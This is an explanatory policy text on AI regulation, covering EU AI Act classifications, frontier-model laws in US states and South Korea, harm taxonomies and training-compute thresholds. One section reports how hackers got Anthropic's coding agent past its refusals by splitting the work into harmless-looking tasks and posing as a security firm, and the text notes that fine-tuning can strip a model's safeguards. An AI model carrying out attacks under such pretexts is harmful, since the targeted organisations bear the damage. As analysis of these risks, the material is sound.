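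Italy's data protection authority acted against a chat service partly because of the data used to train its model. In March 2023 it temporarily stopped ChatGPT from operating in the country, finding among other things that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying algorithms. It let the service return about a month later, after OpenAI had given users more information and more rights over their data. OpenAI did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training. The authority later fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

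OpenAI provided both the model and the service, so the authority was at least addressing the right company. If a small Italian firm had instead rented the model and run the chat service, it could have added notices and age checks but could not have removed anyone's data from the parameters. Sun and colleagues would treat a complaint about training data as a complaint about the model, and a complaint about documents the service looks up as one about the system. A regulator can use this distinction to decide whom to address, but still has to work out what to order when nobody can remove the data selectively.

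### What makes a model general-purpose

The AI Act does define one kind of model, the general-purpose AI model, which shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The Act describes training on a large amount of data by self-supervision, the kind of learning used in pretraining, as typical but not required. The definition covers these models whether the developer sells access to them or lets people download them. It exempts models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

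A large language model clearly qualifies, while one that only reads chest X-rays clearly does not. Cases in between are hard because there is no natural way to count tasks. A model that translates among 100 languages performs one task if translation counts as a single task, or 9,900 if each ordered pair of languages counts separately. The Act also sets no standard for performing a task "competently".

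Burden and colleagues, whose framework Sun and colleagues summarise, try to judge generality by broad abilities that many tasks draw on rather than by counting tasks. These abilities are attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Under this framework, the translation model would be general only if it could also, for example, reason about numbers. This improves on counting tasks, but it still requires tests and passing marks.

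Most governments have avoided the question. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya. They coded five ways in which a definition can bring a model or system into scope:

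- **Description:** it fits a written definition.
- **Capability:** it exceeds a number, such as an amount of training compute or a count of parameters.
- **Context of use:** someone deploys it in a particular way or place.
- **Designation:** a public authority names it.
- **Type of output:** it produces a certain kind of content, such as text or images.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition; Peru, South Africa and Switzerland have none. Fifteen of the seventeen rely only on a description, the type of output, or both. The EU and South Korea also use a number and a power of designation, and only South Korea adds a test of context. The numbers are only proxies for capability, so labelling them "capability" overstates what they measure.

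Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions, just over two thirds of which do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Many define generative AI by what it produces. Singapore's framework uses output alone, so it covers a small picture generator but would not cover a general model that generated no content. Half of the definitions describe a model, and only four describe a system in the AI Act's sense. The vagueness is worst in binding instruments, where it matters most. Of the 20 binding instruments, 15 impose obligations without defining the class of AI they cover. The EU's definitions look the most complete, which is unsurprising because the researchers based their coding scheme partly on the AI Act.

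### Regulating the developer instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to define a law's scope by company rather than by model. Their proposal concerns only the most advanced AI, and they count five to ten US firms that develop it.

One argument for placing the duty on the company is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer may let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. It may also own two models that are fairly safe on their own but more dangerous together, such as a very capable agent that knows no secrets about pathogens and a much weaker model that does. An inspector who examined the models separately could pass both.

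With a company-wide rule, there is also no need to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers constantly adjust, combine and repackage their models, so a law requiring a disclosure for each new model would lead to disputes over which changes create one. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in anything they train, store or run, and report separately when they make a decision with serious risks. They are wary of using dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

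The argument for attaching safety duties to the company draws on banking. US regulators supervise much of finance firm by firm because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, can be approved one at a time, because a manufacturer's later actions seldom make pills that have already left the factory more dangerous. The comparison with banking works well for a chatbot that the developer runs and keeps changing, but less well for a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it.

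Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods. But the law would have to specify which research counts, and the sample wording refers to models that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as a typical person. This again requires a judgment about how general a model is. The problem matters less here because the leading developers would be covered on almost any reading, though a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software might have to argue over whether it is covered.

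A company could try to stay under the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that there are so few firms at the frontier that such a split would be easy to notice.

### Revenue tests and small developers

US states have combined the two approaches. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three states that have enacted laws on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. California's Senate Bill 53, from 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than a set amount of computation. These developers must report critical safety incidents, among other things. They must publish and follow a safety framework only if they and their affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous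 calendar year. New York has since added the same revenue figure to its RAISE Act.

Spending seems a better measure than revenue for deciding which companies have the heavier duties, because an AI company can spend heavily for years before it has many customers. A laboratory with $3 billion of investors' money and nothing to sell could easily exceed a $1 billion spending test but fall below California's revenue threshold. It would then have only the lighter duties, however capable its model was. Revenue is easy to check, though, and counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

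Both measures deliberately exempt small developers. A high enough compute threshold does too, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* counts this exemption as an advantage because it protects competition. The exemption becomes a weakness if the most dangerous abilities are no longer confined to expensive models, because company size is then a poor proxy for danger. A few people could download a capable model and train an adapter on pathogen data without coming near any of these limits.

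Ball and Ramakrishnan answer this objection by saying that the largest developers would still need rules of their own, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement, so they put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

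A rule for large companies can give a government early warning of what advanced models can do, but it cannot stop a small group from using the same abilities once they become cheap. Other laws, based on conduct, have to cover such groups. The AlienChat app's total takings were about a thousandth of California's annual revenue threshold, and authorities still enforced criminal law against its developers, but only after the app had been running for ten months. That delay may be acceptable for obscene chats, but it would not be for a pathogen.

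## Sorting AI by use and by type of harm

Once legislators have decided who bears a safety duty, they still have to distinguish a program that picks job applicants from one that picks songs. They can do this with a taxonomy, or classification scheme, that sorts AI systems by use. Other taxonomies sort the harms AI can cause, so that a regulator or safety team can check whether it has overlooked any.

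### The OECD's five dimensions

The OECD (2022) designed its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* to describe almost any system along five dimensions. For a tool that ranks job applicants, they work roughly as follows:

- **People & Planet** covers the users and everyone else the system affects. Recruiters use the tool, but the applicants live with the results and usually cannot opt out.
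- **Economic Context** covers the sector and the scale of use. A tool that screens applicants for half of a country's large employers matters more than one used by a single bakery.
- **Data & Input** covers where the data come from and who has rights over them. CVs are personal data, and records of past hiring may contain past prejudice.
- **AI Model** covers how the model works and how its developers built it. As the OECD's *What do AI systems and cows have in common?* notes, people often consider neural networks more accurate but less explainable, which matters to an applicant who wants to know why she was rejected.
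- **Task & Output** covers what the system does and how far it acts alone. Suggesting a ranking to a recruiter is different from sending out rejections.

The OECD framework produces a profile of an AI system. Its intended uses, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches framework for classifying AI systems*, include fitting policies to particular applications and providing a basis for risk assessments and incident reports. A common vocabulary helps because two agencies can compare incidents only if they describe systems in the same way. But the framework has no cut-off points, so a legislator would have to decide which profiles are dangerous before attaching a duty to it.

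### The EU's classes

The EU AI Act attaches duties to classes of AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else.

The prohibitions include certain kinds of social scoring, and software that infers employees' emotions, except in medical and safety uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, added prohibitions on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026. The transparency duties require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes. Most other systems have no duties specific to their class.

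A system can be high-risk and also have transparency duties, so the picture of four tiers is slightly misleading. For example, a company that uses an animated AI interviewer to question job applicants and score their answers must meet the high-risk requirements and also tell the applicants that they are talking to a machine.

Article 6(1) sets out one of the two ways a system can become high-risk. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law already covers and that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. The omnibus narrowed this route, so AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

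The other route, Article 6(2), depends on a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area are high-risk. The European Commission reviews the list every year and can amend it, within limits, without new legislation.

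### A CV-screening tool under Article 6

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to classify, for example, software that reads CVs and names the five best applicants for each job. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, date the draft to 19 May and expect it to influence regulators although it is not binding. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

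The company first checks whether its software is an AI system. It is one if it learned from past hiring decisions. Assuming the software does nothing prohibited, the company then turns to Article 6. The software is not part of a regulated product, so only Annex III matters. Point 4(a) of that annex covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

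"Intended" refers to how the provider describes the product in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Having a recruiter make the final decision does not affect the classification. The Commission reasons that human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so adding it cannot exempt a system from that class.

The company can still look for an exemption under Article 6(3). A listed system escapes the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions:

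- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The ranking software meets none of them, because its list strongly influences who gets an interview. The exemption also excludes any listed system that profiles people, so such a system is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or likely performance at work. Estimating how well each applicant would do the job is therefore profiling.

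The table shows how the European Commission would treat some other tools used in hiring.

| Tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Limited task with no material effect on selection |
| Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | Only confirms a fact |
| Looks for bias in past hiring, using anonymised records | Exempt | Studies finished decisions and profiles nobody |
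| Looks for unusual decisions by recruiters and evaluates the recruiters' characteristics | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |
| Searches websites and CV databases for people who match a recruiter's criteria | High-risk | Produces a shortlist |
| Helps an applicant improve her own CV | Outside Annex III | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

Both tools that look at past decisions could meet the third condition, but one also evaluates individual recruiters, which is where the profiling exception makes a difference.

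The line between the CV database and the search tool is less convincing. A recruiter who searches the database for five years' experience and fluent German gets a list of matching people, much like the list the search tool provides. The Commission could say that the recruiter does the selecting with the database and the software does it with the search tool, but a good search function makes that difference small. Vendors will also want to know when a useful order of search results becomes a ranking.

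The Commission counts modules that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a vendor cannot claim the exemption for the CV reader by selling it separately from the ranking software. AI agents also count as one system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholars Ebers, who considers the Act's categories rigid and objects that providers largely certify themselves, and Wachter, who traces broad exemptions in Article 6(3) to industry lobbying. The draft answers part of this criticism by interpreting the four conditions narrowly, but a provider that meets one of them does not have to show separately that its system is harmless. It must still document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration,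 but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the Council refused. They were right to, since without the register an authority would find it hard to know which companies had exempted themselves.

Classifying AI by use directs scrutiny to decisions that can change people's lives, and a company can usually work out its system's class before building anything. But the classes don't reflect how well a system works, so a ranking tool that is wrong once in a thousand cases is in the same class as one that is wrong half the time. Levy and Perl's main complaint is that the Act sets no limit on how often a high-risk system may fail, whereas aviation standards allow a critical function such as flight control at most one failure in a billion hours. Such a limit would be harder to set for hiring, where people disagree about which applicant should have been hired.

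### When the high-risk duties begin

The omnibus delayed the duties for Annex III systems, including CV-screening tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers attributed the delays to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules.

These dates apply mainly to new systems. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could therefore release its CV-screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling new copies of the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

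### Sorting harms by cause and by domain

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of ways AI might cause harm. Peter Slattery and colleagues released it in August 2024, after extracting 777 risks from 43 existing classifications, and have since expanded it. They sort each risk in two ways.

The causal taxonomy has three parts. The *entity* that causes the harm is either a human or an AI system. The *intent* separates intended harms from unexpected ones. The *timing* is either before or after deployment. Each part also has an "other" category for unclear cases.

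The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. For example, if a hiring tool rejects women because it learned from biased records, an AI system has caused the harm unintentionally after deployment, and the domain is discrimination and toxicity.

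The repository is most useful as a checklist. A company that has planned for bias and misuse could go through the domains and realise it had never considered users becoming dependent on its product. The repository is a poor guide to how likely or serious each risk is. In the first version, 51% of the listed risks were caused by AI systems and 34% by humans, but these figures only reflect what people had written about.

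The International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a simpler scheme for general-purpose AI. According to a summary by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, it sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use covers deliberate harm such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of human control. Systemic risks, including lost jobs and fading human skills, come from widespread use and can occur even if the systems work well and nobody means harm.

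This grouping helps decide who should respond. Developers can restrict access to deter criminals and test their systems to reduce malfunctions, but neither measure does much to help translators whose work has disappeared. The two schemes also classify some subjects differently. The Safety Report treats excessive trust in AI as a systemic risk, while the MIT researchers put it under human-computer interaction.

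### One cyberattack under both schemes

In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told the model that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. They broke into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

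Both schemes classify the attack as misuse. The Safety Report places it under malicious use, and the MIT domain taxonomy places it under malicious actors, in a subdomain that combines cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm. In the causal taxonomy, the attack is clearly intentional and occurs after deployment.

The entity is harder to classify. People chose the targets and wanted the data, which suggests a human cause, but the agent carried out most of the steps. "Human" seems the better answer because the attack would not have happened without the hackers. Someone who counted actions would choose "AI", and the next such attack may need even fewer human decisions. The Safety Report avoids this problem because its definition of malicious use requires only that a person intends the harm, however much of the work the AI does.

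The attack also fits a second category in each scheme. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of request, so the model was operating outside its intended limits, which is part of what the Safety Report means by a malfunction. The MIT privacy and security domain also covers attacks on AI systems themselves, including tricking a model out of its safeguards. The model sometimes invented login details that did not work, an ordinary reliability failure that in this case helped the victims. An incident database should therefore allow several labels for each event. If it allows only one, the attack will probably be recorded as misuse, and anyone counting failed safeguards will miss it.

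### Whether use-based classes fit general-purpose models

The AI Act's use-based classes would not have singled out the tool in this attack, because Annex III does not list breaking into computers and a provider that sells a coding agent does not intend it for hacking. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued more broadly that sorting by intended purpose suits systems built for a particular context, and that ChatGPT has no such context. The same model can be used to write poems and to rank job applicants.

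Under its draft guidelines, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as intended, and the whole system as high-risk, if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows a manager using the chatbot to choose staff. This gives providers a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses clearly, but it does not stop customers from ignoring the exclusion.

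Defenders of the Act can reply that it does not sort AI by use alone. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties whatever their customers do with the models, and providers of the most capable models have had heavier ones. This is a good reply for dangers that come from a model's abilities, such as hacking, because the developer can test for those abilities and train the model to refuse requests to use them.

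That reply is weaker for ordinary high-risk uses. A manager at a small firm might paste forty CVs into a general chatbot whose provider has clearly excluded hiring. Because this changes the system's purpose, the firm may become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it would probably be unable to meet. Under the omnibus, the original provider must normally help a new provider with documents and technical access, but it would not have to help here if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The firm could buy a proper recruitment tool instead, which may be what lawmakers want, but the applicants are protected only if the manager knows the rule.

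Lawmakers could also regulate general-purpose systems based on whether they can produce a specific harm, as the new ban on sexual images does. The ban applies even to a provider that never intended such images, if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without much technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. Because this approach is based on what a system can do, it works for an image generator with thousands of legitimate uses. But lawmakers have to specify each harm in advance, and someone has to judge which safeguards are reasonable.

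## Training compute as a legal threshold

A company can usually say in advance what a CV-screening tool is for, but it cannot list everything a general-purpose model will be able to do. Lawmakers who want to single out the most capable models therefore need something they can check before anyone has tested the model. The EU, three US states and South Korea have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. The totals are so large that the laws write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

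Training compute is an amount of work, not a speed. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. The operations a chip performs per second then correspond to the car's speed.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers estimate total training compute because no meter records it. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models covers two methods, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware.

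The architecture-based method usually comes down to one formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a word or a piece of one, and text that the model goes through twice counts twice. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations.

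The hardware-based method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week of 604,800 seconds, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. That figure assumes the chip is never idle for lack of data, but chips in large training runs often achieve around 40% of their top speed. At 40%, a developer would need about 13,000 A100s running for ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations.

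Each method depends on facts that an outsider may not have. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, points out that compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures and that no standard method exists. One check it discusses is comparing the two estimates, since a developer that understated its tokens would also have to understate its chip-hours.

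### Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta published the same figure. It also reported about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and said the chips achieved 38–43% of that. The hardware method then gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10²⁵. Interrupted runs may account for some of the difference. All of these figures are about four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the difference doesn't affect whether this model exceeds it, but a similar error could for a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴.

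Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a year later, has about a trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it divides most of its parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. About 32 billion parameters work on any one token, and the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K2's training compute is under a third of the EU's threshold. Putting all of its trillion parameters into the formula would give 9.3 × 10²⁵, far above the threshold. Kimi K2 used about a thirteenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B but outperformed it on most benchmarks, especially in programming.

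### How the EU uses the numbers

The EU uses one compute threshold to identify general-purpose models and a higher one to identify those with "systemic risk". The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the wide range of distinct tasks it can perform, without giving a number. The European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model with a billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had proposed 10²², so the Commission raised the figure tenfold within months. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech can exceed it and still be too narrow to qualify.

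The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to fall into this class. One is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Benchmarks and other technical tools can show that a model has such capabilities, but the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them.

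On the other route, the Commission designates a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, the quality and amount of its data, its training compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission could therefore designate a model like Kimi K2 despite its low compute, but it would have to gather the evidence first. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is included by default unless its provider successfully argues that it should not be.

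Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may include evidence that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the evidence, the model is still classified as having systemic risk.

The duty to notify can begin before training does, because a developer plans its chips and data months ahead. Erben and colleagues propose that it begin when the developer commits resources to pretraining. They also want the Commission to explain how certain a developer must be that a run will exceed the threshold. This gap matters because a developer that expects to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may decide halfway through to train for another month.

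### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies take a finished model and train it further. The European Commission again used compute to decide when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. According to its *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes the same figure as a presumption within a case-by-case test of whether the change is significant.

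For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is already above the threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning on, say, 10 million tokens can remove the model's safeguards and takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 500,000 times less. The rule spares the thousands of firms that adapt models to their own needs, as the Commission intended. But it does not measure whether a modification has made a model more dangerous, and someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model will not become its provider under this rule.

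California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, proposed a lower threshold. It would have treated a covered model as a new one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold would not have grown with the original model, but it would also have missed the 10-million-token run.

### The US states and South Korea

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first US threshold. It required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a threshold, but the 10²⁶ figure remains in state law.

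California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to train. Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the law by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, repeat the definition almost word for word.

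| Law | Threshold | What else decides coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (indication) | The model can generate language, or images or video from text | Duties since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ (presumption) | The provider can rebut it; the Commission can designate models below it | Duties since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
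| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue, for most duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue, for most duties | Signed; in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Revenue, for most duties | Signed; in force from January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | The system uses the most advanced techniques and threatens serious, widespread harm to life, safety or basic rights | In force since January 2026 |

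Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is above both of the EU's figures but below the 10²⁶ in the other four laws. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is also easier to adjust to an individual case, through rebuttal or designation. SB 53 has neither, so it would class a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, but not a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10²⁵. South Korea's extra conditions can exclude a harmless model, but they make it harder for a company to work out in advance whether the law covers it.

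The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 also covered models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Such a model counted as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the National Law Review. The replacement text, which became law on 27 March 2026 according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, has no such clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test. These changes made New York's law more consistent with California's but removed the only provision in these laws aimed directly at distillation. Illinois followed the amended version in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois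 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The state definitions count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Because the original run counts, a start-up that slightly adjusts a downloaded model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be considered a frontier developer. The definitions are probably better read as excluding the start-up, since they define a developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". The EU's one-third rule is crude, but it makes clear whether a company that modifies an existing model is covered.

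### The case for counting compute

A model's prediction error falls predictably as developers increase its compute, parameters and data together. These regularities, called scaling laws, are the main reason to expect a model with ten times the compute to be more capable. Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models are riskier because people can misuse their abilities and because more people will rely on them. Each step in this argument is weaker than the one before. Prediction error follows compute closely, but particular abilities can arrive abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. The harm an ability causes depends on who uses it and how well others can defend themselves.

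The practical advantages of a compute threshold are easier to defend. A developer can easily estimate compute before training, so it knows in advance whether it will cross the threshold, whereas a test of the finished model can only be run after training. A high threshold also keeps universities and small firms outside the rules.

Compute is also hard to hide. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a very large number of specialised chips, often in a data centre that belongs to someone else, and the owner can check how long the chips ran without seeing the model or its data. Erben and colleagues also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters, because an undeclared run is harder to catch than an understated one. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will normally get a weaker model, which is what the regulator would want.

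Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models to look at and to make companies study the risks. The results of that study should then determine which safeguards a model needs. The EU and state laws mostly follow this pattern. In California, for example, a developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations does not have to stop or ask permission.

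It is acceptable for a filter to catch some harmless models, because their developers lose only the cost of an assessment. Missing dangerous models is much worse, because they may then never be assessed.

### How a capable model can stay below the line

Researchers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. If that rate has held since the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, an ability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP then needs about 10²⁴ now, in December 2026. The estimate is an average over many models and is a weak guide to any one ability, but the comparison between Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2 also suggests that training has become more efficient.

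Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress rather than evasion, and that regulators can adjust the threshold as it happens. Their reply is fair as long as regulators do adjust the threshold.

Distillation can give a small model some of what a large one learned, using far less compute than the large model's training took. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, write a trillion tokens of worked answers and trains a model of 8 billion parameters on them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because there is no learning step, so the answers take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the small model adds about 5 × 10²², bringing the total to less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, which covers the compute used to write the answers but apparently not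 the compute used to train the model that wrote them. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

Another problem is whether to count the compute used for reinforcement learning. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining. They observed that scaling laws describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total and never more than about 14% in the large models they knew of, and that other companies repeat fine-tuning many times. They also acknowledged that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. Their advice is now out of date. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented reinforcement learning as using about as much compute as pretraining, so counting only pretraining would have missed about half the total. The EU and the states were right to include the later stages.

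Including them makes the calculation harder, however. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn from only some of the attempts it generates, so a developer cannot just multiply 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The developer has to count the compute used to generate attempts separately from the compute used to learn from them, or estimate the total from chip-hours.

None of these laws counts inference compute, the operations a model performs when people use it. A model that reasons for an hour before answering, or makes a hundred attempts and picks the best, can solve problems it would get wrong if it answered at once. A developer can therefore make its product more capable without using more training compute. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps providers comply with the Act, partly addresses this omission. Its signatories accept that they should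 consider the computing power available at inference when they assess a model's risks, but they make that assessment only for models already in the systemic-risk class.

### A threshold that ages in both directions

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, while the largest developers keep using more. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows 32-fold in two and a half years. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses some models with the abilities that worried lawmakers, while also covering developers other than the leaders.

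The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter complained about the second problem in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They thought 10²⁵ might have been right when it applied to a handful of models, but cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. The research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 by June 2025, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. Many of Epoch's figures are estimates, because developers often keep their compute secret, and the number must be considerably higher by now. The number of providers may be smaller, since one company can have several models above the threshold.

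The chairs suggested four remedies: raise the compute threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on something other than compute, or announce that enforcement will concentrate on risks specific to the frontier. Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

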